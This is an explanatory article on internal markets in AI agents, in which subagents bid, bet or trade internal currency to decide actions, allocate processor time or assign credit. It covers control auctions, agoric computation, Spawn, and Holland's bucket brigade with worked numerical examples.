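# Internal markets: agents whose decisions come from subagents that trade, bid and bet

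## What does it mean for one agent to decide through an internal market?

In an internal market, the parts of a single agent settle what it believes or does by paying one another. The agent may be a program, a robot or, on some theories, a person. Each part, called a subagent, bids, bets or trades on its own account, using an internal currency that buys nothing outside the agent. A subagent's balance of this currency is its wealth, which limits how much it can offer. Subagents whose bids and bets turn out well grow richer and gain influence over the agent.

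*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of the mind as a society from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the mind to a political state, to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in the 1980s. Payments between the parts came in the same decade with John Holland's bucket brigade, a rule by which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Neural networks later displaced such designs. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) argues that language models are a reason to return to them. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) have since built markets out of language models.

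All these designs address the problem of choosing one action when subagents disagree. For example, a household robot might have three subagents, one for charging the battery, one for cleaning and one for exploring unmapped rooms, but be able to take only one action at a time. The subagents can disagree about facts, as when the cleaning subagent puts a 90% probability on the kitchen floor being dirty and the exploring subagent puts it at 30%. They can also agree about the floor but disagree about whether a clean kitchen is worth more than a new map. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated house robot that had to vacuum, recharge, watch strangers and put out fires, and found that no strict ranking of the goals was best.

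The simplest way to settle disagreements between subagents is a fixed weighted sum. Every subagent scores every action, the designer multiplies the scores by set weights, and the action with the highest total wins. This works if the scores share a scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) treat rival moral theories as subagents of one learner, and they point out that a theory counting in "micro-utils" would outweigh one counting in "utils". Voting avoids this problem by fixing each subagent's influence in advance. In one of their schemes, each theory has a budget of votes to spend over an episode and can't recover spent votes until the next episode. Subagents in a market also spend, but they can earn the money back. The subagent that wins control earns income if its action leads somewhere valuable and takes a loss if it does not, so its later influence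 depends on its record instead of staying at a weight or voting budget set by the designer.

### Auctions for control and markets in beliefs

A control auction sells the right to choose the agent's next action. Each subagent submits a bid, and the highest bidder chooses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, provides a natural basis for the bids. Humphrys observes in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that such a learner has a favourite action and also a number for how much each action is worth to it.

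The price the winner pays can differ from its bid. In a first-price auction the two are equal, so a subagent that values control at 9 and bids 9 gains nothing by winning. It does better to bid less and risk losing. When bidders do this, the prize may go to someone other than the bidder who values it most. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting loss. A Vickrey auction charges the winner the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is 3, a bidder who values control at 9 pays 3 whether it bids 9 or 5, and misses a profitable purchase if it bids 2. If the rival bids 10, outbidding it means paying 10 for something worth 9. Bidding the true value is therefore the best policy whatever the others do, at least within a single auction.

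In a belief market, subagents trade bets on statements or events. For example, a contract might pay one coin if the kitchen floor turns out to be dirty. At a price of 0.6 coins, a subagent that thinks the probability of a dirty floor is 0.9 expects to profit by buying the contract, while one that thinks it is 0.3 expects to profit by selling. The agent uses the price at which purchases match sales as its own probability. The best-known design of this type is logical induction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh summarize it as assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences based on their prices in a market that pays out, roughly, when someone proves the sentence.

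Beliefs, like scores, can also be combined with fixed weights and no market. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) draws on two standard rules. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 pool to 0.60 under the linear rule and to about 0.66 under the logarithmic one. Because the weights are fixed, a subagent keeps the same weight under either rule even if it is wrong every day.

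Control auctions aggregate choices and belief markets aggregate probabilities, and neither output can replace the other. A subagent may bid 7 for control because it is certain of a reward of 7 or because it sees a 70% chance of a reward of 10, so the auctioneer cannot infer the subagent's probabilities from its bid. Similarly, a price of 0.6 on the claim that the floor is dirty does not determine whether the agent should clean it. An agent with only a belief market needs a further rule for choosing actions based on prices.

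### Three subagents over two steps

The robot can show how money moves in a control auction. Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning helps. A state is the situation in which the subagents bid, here the charge in the battery and the condition of the floor. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. For action $a$ in state $s$, leading to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and without discounting later rewards,

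$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right].$$

The robot gets no reward for charging its battery, but it cannot clean without doing so. Deciding how much of a later reward to credit to an earlier step like this is called the credit assignment problem, and payments between subagents are one way to solve it.

Suppose each subagent starts with 10 coins. The battery is low, the floor is dirty, and cleaning it will bring a reward of 9. The auction is first-price and uses Qi and colleagues' payment rule. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, except the first winner, which pays "the house", an account outside the market.

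| | Charge | Clean | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bid at step 1, battery low | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Balance after step 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Bid at step 2, battery full | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Balance after paying for step 2 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Balance after the reward of 9 | 13 | 12 | 10 |

The charging subagent wins step 1 and pays 4 to the house. The cleaning subagent wins step 2, pays 7 to the charging subagent and collects the reward of 9. A winner's profit is its reward plus what its successor pays it, minus what it paid, so charging earns 0 + 7 − 4 = 3 and cleaning earns 9 + 0 − 7 = 2. The charging subagent made money without receiving any reward because a robot with a full battery was worth 7 to the next buyer. Its wealth share, or fraction of all the coins, rose from 33% to 37%. The total rose from 30 to 35 only because 9 coins came in as reward and 4 went to the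 house. The payment of 7 created no money, a condition known as credit conservation.

If the exploring subagent had bid 5 at step 1, it would have won and sent the robot off with a low battery. If the robot then stopped in the hall, no subagent would pay for the next step, and the exploring subagent would have 5 coins left. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version, no subagent can bid more than it owns, so after a few failed trips the exploring subagent could no longer outbid any subagent that made a serious bid.

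The bids in the table are well below the Q-values. Charging at step 1 and cleaning at step 2 are each worth 9, since each leads to the clean floor. If both subagents bid 9, the robot would behave the same way, but each subagent would pay out exactly what it took in. Gemp and colleagues treat zero profit as a reason for independent firms to stay out of a market. This is much less of a concern within a single robot, because its designer can compel the subagents to bid. But both useful subagents would finish with 10 coins, the same as the exploring subagent that did nothing, so the designer could no longer tell from their wealth which of them had helped.

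The price rule affects which subagents get rich. Under a Vickrey rule with the same bids, the charging subagent pays 2 coins for step 1 and the cleaning subagent pays 3 for step 2. If those 3 coins go to the charging subagent, it finishes with 11 and the cleaning subagent with 16. If the charging subagent instead receives the full 7 that the cleaning subagent bid, the other 4 coins have to come from outside, and the market no longer conserves credit.

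### When the highest bidder should not win

Humphrys gives an example in which selling control to the highest bidder goes wrong. Subagent A values action 1 at 1.1 and action 2 at 1.0. Subagent B values them at 0 and 0.9. If each bids the value of its favourite action, A wins and takes action 1, for a combined value of 1.1. Action 2 would have given A only 0.1 less and raised the combined value to 1.9.

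Pareto optimality, economists' usual minimum standard, does not rule this out. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Both actions meet this standard, because moving to action 2 would leave A 0.1 worse off. But if A and B can trade in a common currency, B could pay A 0.3 to take action 2. A would then have 1.3 and B 0.6, and both would gain. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) argues for markets between separate, self-interested agents on the grounds that voluntary trades are Pareto improvements as long as they do not harm outsiders. A plain control auction does not allow this trade, because the winner makes the whole decision and pays its predecessor, while the losers neither pay nor receive anything.

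How much this matters depends on how often such conflicts arise. Humphrys expected the highest-value rule to do badly in the simulated house, but it scored 15.3 points per 100 steps, compared with 13.4 for a rule giving control to the subagent with the most to lose and 6.3 for a single learner with no subagents. Humphrys's explanation is that when one subagent in this house could give way with little loss, the other usually could too. The result is evidence for letting the highest bidder act, but it doesn't show whether payments alone could have produced the right bids, because the subagents paid nothing and Humphrys set their strengths by an evolutionary search that used the robot's overall score.

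An agent made of subagents is coherent as a whole if its preferences can be described as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its subagents' utilities is coherent by definition. In a market, the subagents' weights change with their wealth, so the agent's coherence has to be shown separately.

### Hayek's argument, moved indoors

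The main intellectual source for these designs is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an essay about whole economies. Hayek argued that planners and many economists had misunderstood the economic problem, because no single mind has all the facts about resources and preferences. If one did, the problem of finding the best use of the resources would be "purely one of logic". Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which steamer is sailing half empty, and it is lost when someone compiles it into statistics for a central office.

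Hayek argues that prices get around this problem because people can act well on a price without knowing its cause. In the essay's example, tin becomes scarce, either because of a new use or because a source has failed. Users of tin don't need to know which. They see the higher price and use less, demand moves to substitutes, and the adjustment spreads through the economy though hardly anyone knows the original cause. Hayek adds that even a single mind with all the data would not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would assign a value to each scarce resource and use those values to adjust the plan. He thinks prices coordinate different people in the way these values coordinate the parts of one person's plan.

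In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied the argument to software. They argued that knowledge about which computations deserve memory and processor time is scattered over thousands of programs, and that fixed rules in an operating system cannot take account of it. With prices, each program can follow a local rule and make something only if it sells for more than its inputs cost. Chang and colleagues apply the same contrast to learning, comparing ordinary training, in which one central objective adjusts every part of the system, to a command economy and their own auctions to a market economy.

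Hayek's argument for markets is weaker inside a single agent. He assumes that the facts never reach a single mind, but the designer of a robot can often read every subagent's memory and pool the contents. The remaining reason to use a market is that pooling this information and planning with it takes resources, though running a market does too. Miller and Drexler concede that for small enough transactions the accounting would use more resources than flexible prices could save, and they expect "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

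Hayek also assumed that the person on the spot knows something worth expressing in a price. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) find that current AI agents know too little about their own abilities for this assumption to hold. Showing a model a brief summary of its past behaviour improved its self-assessment, but the result still fell far short of what was possible. Gemp and colleagues accordingly train a small separate network for each language model to learn from past payments what a given state is worth to that model, instead of asking the model to name a price.

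### A design or a model of a mind

An internal market can be a system an engineer builds or a hypothesis about how an existing mind works, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

An internal market should outperform the alternatives, and the market should be the reason it does. Qi and colleagues tested theirs on MATH, a set of competition problems, using copies of a small language model restricted to short outputs and separate roles. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without restrictions. Their tests on financial research questions are more informative because they removed one component at a time. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction and 26.0% without the step that replaces bankrupt subagents with amended versions. These figures suggest that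 replacing subagents contributed far more than auctioning control among them.

Anyone who claims that a person or a neural network contains an internal market would have to find a quantity that behaves like a subagent's balance. If an exploring subagent overpays for a fruitless trip in the morning, it has less to bid in the evening, even on an unrelated question, and its influence should stay low until it earns again. Good performance by a market model is little evidence that a brain contains a market, since the brain may lack one however useful it would have been. A good fit to a person's choices isn't enough either, because a weighted sum might fit them equally well. A mind can also be divided without a market. The doctoral thesis in which Humphrys developed the house robot considers a "decentralised model of mind" made of competing selfish behaviours, but those behaviours have no balance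 to run down, and neither do beliefs pooled with fixed weights.

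## How can programs inside one computer buy and sell resources?

The first markets of this kind were engineering designs for sharing a computer. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at a time. As *Markets and Computation* recounts, each user received tokens according to their priority and bid them on paper for blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the displaced user could try for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. Users could not trade tokens or lower a bid. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011), users learned to bid properly over time.

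Twenty years after Sutherland, whose bidders were people, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that the programs inside a computer should do the bidding. They called this agoric computation, after the Greek word for a marketplace, agora. *Markets and Computation* makes the general case, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* (1988) gives algorithms, and Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) compares markets with other evolving systems. The subagents are "objects", anything from a small piece of code to a large running database. They buy processor time and memory, not control of the agent's next action.

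### Ownership

A market needs property that participants can't simply take. In an agoric system, no object can read or alter the contents of another. An object can contact another only if its creator gave it access, a third object passed the access on, or it created the other object itself. Some operating systems already protected data in this way. Miller and Drexler extended the idea to blocks of memory and slices of processor time, so that each has an owner and can be transferred only with the owner's consent.

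The round-robin scheduler, a common type, lacks this protection. It gives every process an equal turn, so three processes get a third of the time each. If one of them starts two copies of itself, it and its copies together get three fifths of the time, and the other two processes drop to a fifth each. In an agoric system, the copies would have to pay for their turns.

When one object requests a service from another, it includes access to an expense account, and the second object pays its costs from that account. If the second object needs help from a third, it passes the access on. The person using the computer therefore pays for all the work their request sets off. If that person also owns the machine, the money returns to them, but the payments still record what each piece of work costs.

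### A processor auction with rising bids

Auctioning processor time has a peculiar difficulty. A program must be running to change its bid, but a program that bids too little never runs. Drexler and Miller compare this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their solution is to let bids rise while the programs wait. A bid that opens at $b_0$ at time $t_0$ and rises at rate $r$ has reached, by time $t$,

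$$b(t) = b_0 + r\,(t - t_0).$$

At the start of each time slice, the highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid, as in a Vickrey auction. It can then enter a new bid.

Suppose three programs share a robot's processor. One processes camera images, one draws a map and one compresses old logs. Their bids for each slice of processor time rise by 5, 3 and 2 coins per slice, respectively, and a program's bid restarts from zero after it wins.

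| Slice | Camera bid | Map bid | Log bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Camera | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Map | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Camera | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Log | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 2 | Camera | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 4 | Map | 5 |

At slice 7 the bids are 10, 3 and 6 again, so the pattern of slices 3 to 6 repeats from then on. The camera program gets half the slices and the other two get a quarter each. The log program runs even though its bid rises most slowly. With a fixed bid of 2 it would never run, because the winning bid never falls below 5. The price keeps moving between 5 and 9 even though the programs' needs haven't changed.

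Drexler and Miller estimate that at a stable price $P$, a program whose bid rises by $R$ per slice gets about $R/P$ of the slices. With many similar bidders, the second-highest bid is close to the highest, and the price settles near the sum of all the programs' rates of increase. In this example the rates sum to 10, so the shares would be 50%, 30% and 20%. But with only three bidders, the top two bids are far apart, and the average price in the repeating pattern is only 6.5.

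If the auctioneer limits opening bids, any program that raises its bid at the fastest rate will eventually run, because once its bid has passed the limit, no newcomer can get ahead of it. This guarantee covers only programs that can pay, because when a program's account can't cover its bid, the auctioneer replaces the bid with a fixed one equal to the remaining balance. If every program starts its bid at zero and raises it at the fastest rate, the auction reduces to a round-robin. When programs bid differently, an urgent program can pay to run sooner, while a patient one can choose a slow rate and tend to run when demand is low and time is cheap.

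### Rent as garbage collection

Garbage collection clears memory of data that no program will use again. A conventional collector follows references from the running programs and frees whatever it can't reach. In Drexler and Miller's scheme, landlords own the memory and auction it, and the highest unsuccessful bid sets the rent. Objects pay in advance, and the landlord evicts those that can't pay. Popular objects cover the rent from the fees they charge. Rarely used objects can charge a retainer to those that might need them. One of the paper's examples is an object containing plans for the next asteroid impact, which may never have earned a fee but could still be worth keeping.

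Two useless objects on different companies' machines can appear to be in use because they refer to each other, even if nothing else refers to them. A garbage collector could discover that both are useless by moving them onto one machine, but this would expose one company's data to the other. Rent removes them without that move. Suppose each object pays the other a retainer of 2 coins per period and pays its landlord 1 coin per period in rent. The retainers cancel out, so the pair loses 2 coins per period. If they have 10 coins between them, they run out after five periods and the landlords evict them.

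Retainers also create a free-rider problem. If ten objects rely on one rarely used service, each gains by letting the other nine pay to keep it. Splitting the bill equally fails because several clients can pose as one by going through a middleman. Drexler and Miller propose that the service add a surcharge to each use and return the money to clients as dividends, in proportion to the retainers they paid earlier. A retainer then becomes an investment, though the right surcharge depends on forecasts of future use. They concede that the scheme takes far more computing resources to run than ordinary garbage collection, and recommend it only for large, long-lived objects, which can use a conventional collector internally.

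### Spawn

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built and measured *Spawn*, a market for idle time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine sold its next slice of time, often 60 seconds, in a second-price auction. The buyers were tasks such as simulations made up of many independent random trials. A user supplied money at a steady rate to a manager program, which divided it among subtasks that could divide it further. Managers could not create money, so a simulation could spread to more machines when time was cheap but had to shrink when prices rose.

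Running the market used about 10% of the machines' capacity with 60-second slices and 7.6% with 120-second slices. Waldspurger and colleagues traced most of this to detailed logging and a shared file server, so the auctions themselves used less.

Funding worked fairly well as a way to set the priority of tasks. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three tasks with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With funding of 10:5:1 on 36 machines, the machine-time ratio was 12.11:4.68:1, so the best-funded task got 68% of the time for 62.5% of the money. In a test on six real machines, a new task with 70% of the funding won its first auction after 155 seconds and then took about 60% of the capacity.

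Average prices were also as expected. Six machines sharing 6 cents of funding per second should each charge 1 cent per second, and the measured average was 0.98 cents, with fluctuations of about 13%. When a new task doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few rounds of auctions. But prices could differ between machines in networks where each machine communicated only with its neighbours, because well-funded tasks clustered together and pushed up local prices. This continued until the researchers programmed managers to fund only their cheapest subtasks. Even then, prices took longer to even out in larger networks.

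Waldspurger and colleagues also examined a single auction with rising bids, like the one Drexler and Miller had proposed. Three bidders received 3, 2 and 1 dollars per auction. The price averaged 6 dollars, equal to their total funding, but swung between 3 and 8. Changing only the tie-breaking rule changed the size of the swings. Over a long run the bidders won in the ratio 3.43:2:1, but the ratio varied considerably over shorter periods. The researchers concluded that it would be better to drop the auction and divide processor time in direct proportion to funding, which produces the intended shares and a steady price.

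Their conclusion is a serious objection to the rising-bid auction, since an auction that only approximates a known ratio adds overhead and noise, but it doesn't settle who should set the ratio. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that no single set of weights works if the value of tasks changes over time. Users can't set the weights because they would always ask for the highest, and administrators are slow and make mistakes. A budget gives users a reason to hold back, because they can't spend the same money later. In *Tycoon*, Lai, Fine and Huberman, who had worked on Spawn, therefore kept a market but based it on a scheduling rule called Auction Share. Their preliminary tests showed short delays and high fairness.

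### Claims on resources

In Spawn, people decided how much money each simulation received, and the market converted those budgets into shares of the machines, whether or not the simulations were worth running. A useful result earned a task nothing unless its manager chose to give it more money. A high price for processor time therefore showed that well-funded tasks were competing for the machines, but all of those tasks could have been useless. In a full agoric system, prices would also reflect users' judgements of the services that objects sold them.

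Processor time, unlike control of a robot, can be split between subagents. A market can in principle find the best way to divide such a resource. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* cites a theorem by Ygge about separable problems, in which the total to be maximised is a sum of separate terms, such as one for each program. Any such problem can be set up as a market, and the competitive equilibrium, if one exists, is the optimal solution. A central planner with the same information could compute the same answer, so the theorem alone is no reason to prefer a market.

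### Trading costs and trust

Drexler and Miller suggest reducing the overhead of accounting by charging at random. Suppose processor time costs 2 coins per millisecond. The system could check at random moments, on average 100 milliseconds apart, and charge 200 coins to whichever program is running. A program that runs a tenth of the time would pay a tenth of the charges on average, and most short runs would need no accounting. Trading less often also reduces overhead. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a market at Google in which users bid for long-term quotas of computing resources instead of individual slices of time.

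The need for trust is harder to remove, because the underlying system has to stop objects from forging money or overwriting each other's memory. Miller and Drexler argue that adding a secure layer on top of an insecure system is not enough, because programs in the lower layer can ignore its rules. Machines that distrust each other also need a trusted third machine to act as a bank. Spawn had no real defence against forged currency or cheating.

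Secure ownership would not prevent all dishonesty. In the storage scheme, a service could keep the dividends it owes or understate its costs to attract clients. Drexler and Miller's main remedy is for objects to use the same standard code for these transactions and to trust other objects that can prove they use it. This is easiest inside a single agent, where one designer can write the code that keeps all the balances.

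### Learning and intelligence

Miller and Drexler hoped that agoric systems would do more than allocate machines. They expected people to put their knowledge into software objects if those objects could earn fees, and they expected that the system as a whole could become intelligent. They measure intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By this measure, they argue, human society is more intelligent than any individual.

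Human society is made up of intelligent people, so the analogy alone can't show that simple programs would do well in a market, as Miller and Drexler acknowledge. They cite experiments by Spencer Star in which software traders with simple decision rules achieved efficiency comparable to that of human traders in laboratory markets. This is good evidence that simple programs can trade, but finding an efficient price for a given good is a much narrower task than the ones Miller and Drexler had in mind.

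*Comparative Ecology* also predicts that objects will improve through selection. In its "direct market", successful objects buy more processing power and make varied copies of themselves. The paper argues that markets favour cooperation, whereas biological ecosystems tend towards predation, and that charging for resources would prevent the parasites that had troubled Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat. Spawn did not test these predictions, because its programmers wrote the bidding and funding strategies themselves.

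Selection also depends on credit assignment. Minsky warned in 1961 that if a program makes a million decisions in winning a game of chess, giving each one a millionth of the credit would make learning impossibly slow. Miller and Drexler answered that objects would negotiate how to divide profits and risks before working together, and that competition would reward those that negotiated well. They expected early systems to rely on simpler rules, perhaps no more flexible than the bucket brigade.

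## How do simple rules pay each other for setting up a reward?

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, devised the bucket brigade for classifier systems, which are programs made of many if-then rules that compete to act. Each rule is a subagent, and its wealth is a number called its strength. In the bucket brigade, each winning rule pays the winner before it.

### Rules and messages

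The rules communicate through a shared list of messages, each a string of zeros and ones. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that can also contain the symbol #, which matches either digit. The condition 1## matches four messages (100, 101, 110 and 111), while 1#1 matches only two. When a rule's condition matches a message on the list, the rule offers a new message, which may trigger other rules or move a motor.

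Holland and Burks's patent *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, granted in 1987, gives nine rules for a robot that finds an object and drives up to it. One rule fires when the object is left of centre and posts message 4. Another responds to message 4 by posting message 8, which turns the robot's gaze 15 degrees to the left. The first rule doesn't move anything itself, but the second would never fire without it.

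The system repeats the following cycle:

1. The sensors add their messages to the list.
2. Every rule with a matching condition offers a new message and bids for a place on the next list.
3. The list has limited room, so only the messages with the highest bids get onto it.
4. Each winner pays its bid to the rule that posted the message it responded to. If it needed several messages, the rules that posted them split the payment equally.
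5. If the system has reached a goal, every active rule receives the payoff.

A rule's bid is the product of its strength, a constant, and the number of non-# characters in its condition. A specific rule therefore outbids a general one of equal strength, so it can act as an exception. Unlike the control auctions described earlier, this auction can have several winners at once.

The bucket brigade can only rank the rules it already has. To make new ones, Holland and Burks use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. It copies two strong rules, cuts both copies at the same random point and swaps the ends. For example, cutting 1##0 and 01#1 in the middle produces 1##1 and 01#0. The new rules replace the weakest ones, and the two originals stay in the system. Occasionally the algorithm also changes a single character at random.

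### A chain of three rules

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analysed a simplified version in which one rule acts at each step and bids a fixed fraction $b$ of its strength. If rule $i$ acts and rule $j$ acts next, the strength of rule $i$ changes to

$$S_i \leftarrow S_i - b\,S_i + b\,S_j + r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is any reward that rule $i$ receives from the environment. The last rule in a chain has no successor, so it receives only the reward.

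Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10% of its strength, and C's action brings a reward of 50. A responds to a message from the sensors, so its payment leaves the system.

| Strength after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trial 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Trial 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| Trial 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
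| Trial 10 | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| Trial 50 | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first trial, C pays 10 and receives 50, while A and B each pay 10 and receive 10. On the second, C bids 14 because it is now stronger, so B gains 4. On the third, B bids 10.4, so A gains 0.4. A has done its job correctly on every trial, but the reward does not affect its strength until the third.

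C stops gaining strength when its bid equals the reward of 50, which happens at a strength of 500. B then receives 50 for each action, so its strength also rises to 500, and then A's does too. Grefenstette proves that all the rules in a chain of any length have equal strength once payments balance. On every trial, 50 coins then enter the chain at C and 50 leave at A, and no rule makes a profit.

A rule's strength is therefore both its balance and a forecast of its earnings. Because a rule always bids a tenth of its strength, its strength settles at ten times what it usually earns. A rule that never earns anything loses a tenth of its strength each time it wins, so its rivals soon outbid it.

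### The comparison with temporal difference learning

Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton analysed in 1988, is a standard method for predicting future reward. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward still to come from each state $s$. After a step to state $s'$ with reward $r$, and without discounting later rewards, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr],$$

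where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a step without reward, the bucket brigade's update can be written as $S_i \leftarrow S_i + b\,(S_j - S_i)$. This is the same formula, with strengths in place of state values and the bid fraction in place of $\alpha$. Both methods adjust a prediction towards the next one without waiting for the final outcome. Grefenstette thought it might be an advantage to attach the numbers to rules, since there are usually too many states to keep a number for each.

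The comparison leaves out competition between rules. In Sutton's setting, the predictions don't affect which state comes next, but in a classifier system, strengths decide which rule acts, and therefore which rule pays the previous one and how much. Suppose a rule D that earns no reward competes with C in the chain above. D starts with a strength of 150, and the higher bidder wins each trial. D wins the first four trials, and its payments raise B's strength from 100 to about 109 even though the system has earned nothing. By the fifth trial, D's strength has fallen to 98, and C takes over.

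In this example the error corrects itself. But Chang and colleagues point out that Sutton's convergence proof does not cover competing agents. Before their own work in 2020, they knew of no proof that rules for updating bids in such a market would also maximise the whole system's reward.

### Long chains

Some credit moves back one rule per trial, but most of it takes much longer. In the example, C gets halfway from 100 to 500 on trial 7, B on trial 17 and A on trial 27. Each additional rule adds about ten trials, so the first rule in a chain of twenty would need nearly 200 trials to get halfway.

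This delay is especially harmful when a genetic algorithm is also replacing weak rules. After three trials, A is the weakest of the three rules and the most likely to be replaced, though C can't earn anything without it. Rules that cooperate in a chain also compete to survive and reproduce, a conflict Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg discussed in their 1989 review of classifier systems. They suggested grouping linked rules into "corporations" that the genetic algorithm would treat as units.

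The robot routine in the patent includes a partial remedy. Its ninth rule responds to messages from the four rules that report the object's location, so it stays active throughout the search. When the robot arrives, this rule collects the payoff directly. On the next run it bids more and pays that bid to whichever reporting rule fired first, however long the search takes. Grefenstette mentions that earlier classifier systems had trouble with chains of about eight steps unless designers added such "bridge" rules. But to write a bridge rule, the designer has to know roughly where the chain begins and ends, which is part of what the system was supposed to learn.

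Wilson proposed a hierarchy instead. A system learning how to behave in a restaurant would have one chain for entering, getting a table and eating, and a separate chain for finding and opening the door. Each chain would be short, so credit would pass through fewer links.

### Rules that apply in more than one situation

Even with unlimited time, a rule's strength can be misleading. Grefenstette built a small example in which one rule, R6, could fire in two states. It led to a reward of 1,000 in the first state and to nothing in the second. Earlier, the system had to choose between R4, which led to the second state, and R5, which led to a guaranteed reward of 300.

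R5 was the right choice, but after 1,000 episodes R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 only 300. R6 had a single strength for both states, so it paid R4 for leading to the bad state with what it earned in the good one. R4's income correctly predicted its next payment but was unrelated to the reward that followed.

Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with profit sharing, a modified version of the method Holland and Judith Reitman used in 1978. Under profit sharing, every rule that acted pays one bid when the final reward arrives and receives the same fraction of that reward. This reduced R4's strength to 4, and the average reward was 628 out of a possible 650, compared with 526 for the bucket brigade.

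In a harder test with eight decisions per episode and a maximum reward of 1,000, the bucket brigade averaged 468, profit sharing 632 and random choice 250. Grefenstette did not consider these results conclusive, because they depended on many settings that researchers had little experience tuning. Profit sharing also has drawbacks. It must keep a record of which rules acted, it depends on a sensible division into episodes, and it may not work well when several chains run in parallel.

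The bucket brigade was still useful for identifying which rules worked together, since rules in the same chain tend to have similar strengths. Grefenstette's system, RUDI, chose actions by profit sharing and used bucket brigade strengths only to keep related rules together during breeding. It averaged 943 on the harder test, compared with 791 for a similar system without the grouping.

### Choosing a rule by its strength

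Grefenstette's systems picked rules at random, with probabilities proportional to their bids. This lets the system test weaker rules, but it also means the system never stops using them. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, an economics lecture, illustrates this with a result by Brian Arthur and Carl Simon. Each of two rules plays a different slot machine, one that pays 3 on average and one that pays 1, and each rule's strength is its machine's average payoff. After 20,000 pulls, the system still chooses the better machine only 75% of the time, so it earns about 2.5 per pull instead of 3, even though its strengths are correct.

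Smith (2008) points out in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* that rules in a classifier system are also generally indifferent to risk. In the bucket brigade, a rule that always earns 50 has the same average strength as one that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. A designer who wants a cautious robot would have to build in the caution separately.

### Accuracy in place of wealth

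In 1995 Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system in which each rule predicts the reward that will follow its action and keeps a record of its errors. The system uses the predictions to choose actions, but its genetic algorithm favours the rules that predict most accurately, whereas earlier classifier systems favoured those with the highest expected reward.

Grefenstette's example shows why this helps. R7, the rule that follows R5, reliably leads to a reward of 300. A genetic algorithm based on strength would be more likely to delete R7 than R4, even though R7 is part of the best route available from that point. Under XCS, R7 would do well because its prediction of 300 is always right. R6 would do badly because no single number can predict both 1,000 and 0. The genetic algorithm would favour narrower versions of R6 that apply in only one of the two states.

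XCS achieves this by giving up the market. Rules do not pay one another, and XCS updates their predictions by a method close to temporal difference learning. No rule has a balance to spend, however large the reward it predicts, and a rule that predicts a small reward can survive indefinitely.

### Conserving credit

Other researchers kept the market and changed its accounting. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, object that Holland's system can create money, which may cause inflation. In the patent's version, payments between rules balance, but every rule active at the goal receives the whole payoff. If ten rules are active, a payoff of 50 adds 500 to the money in the system. Replacing a bankrupt rule with a new one that has its own starting balance also adds money. Giving every active rule the whole payoff also invites free-riding,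 because a rule can collect it merely by being active at the right moment.

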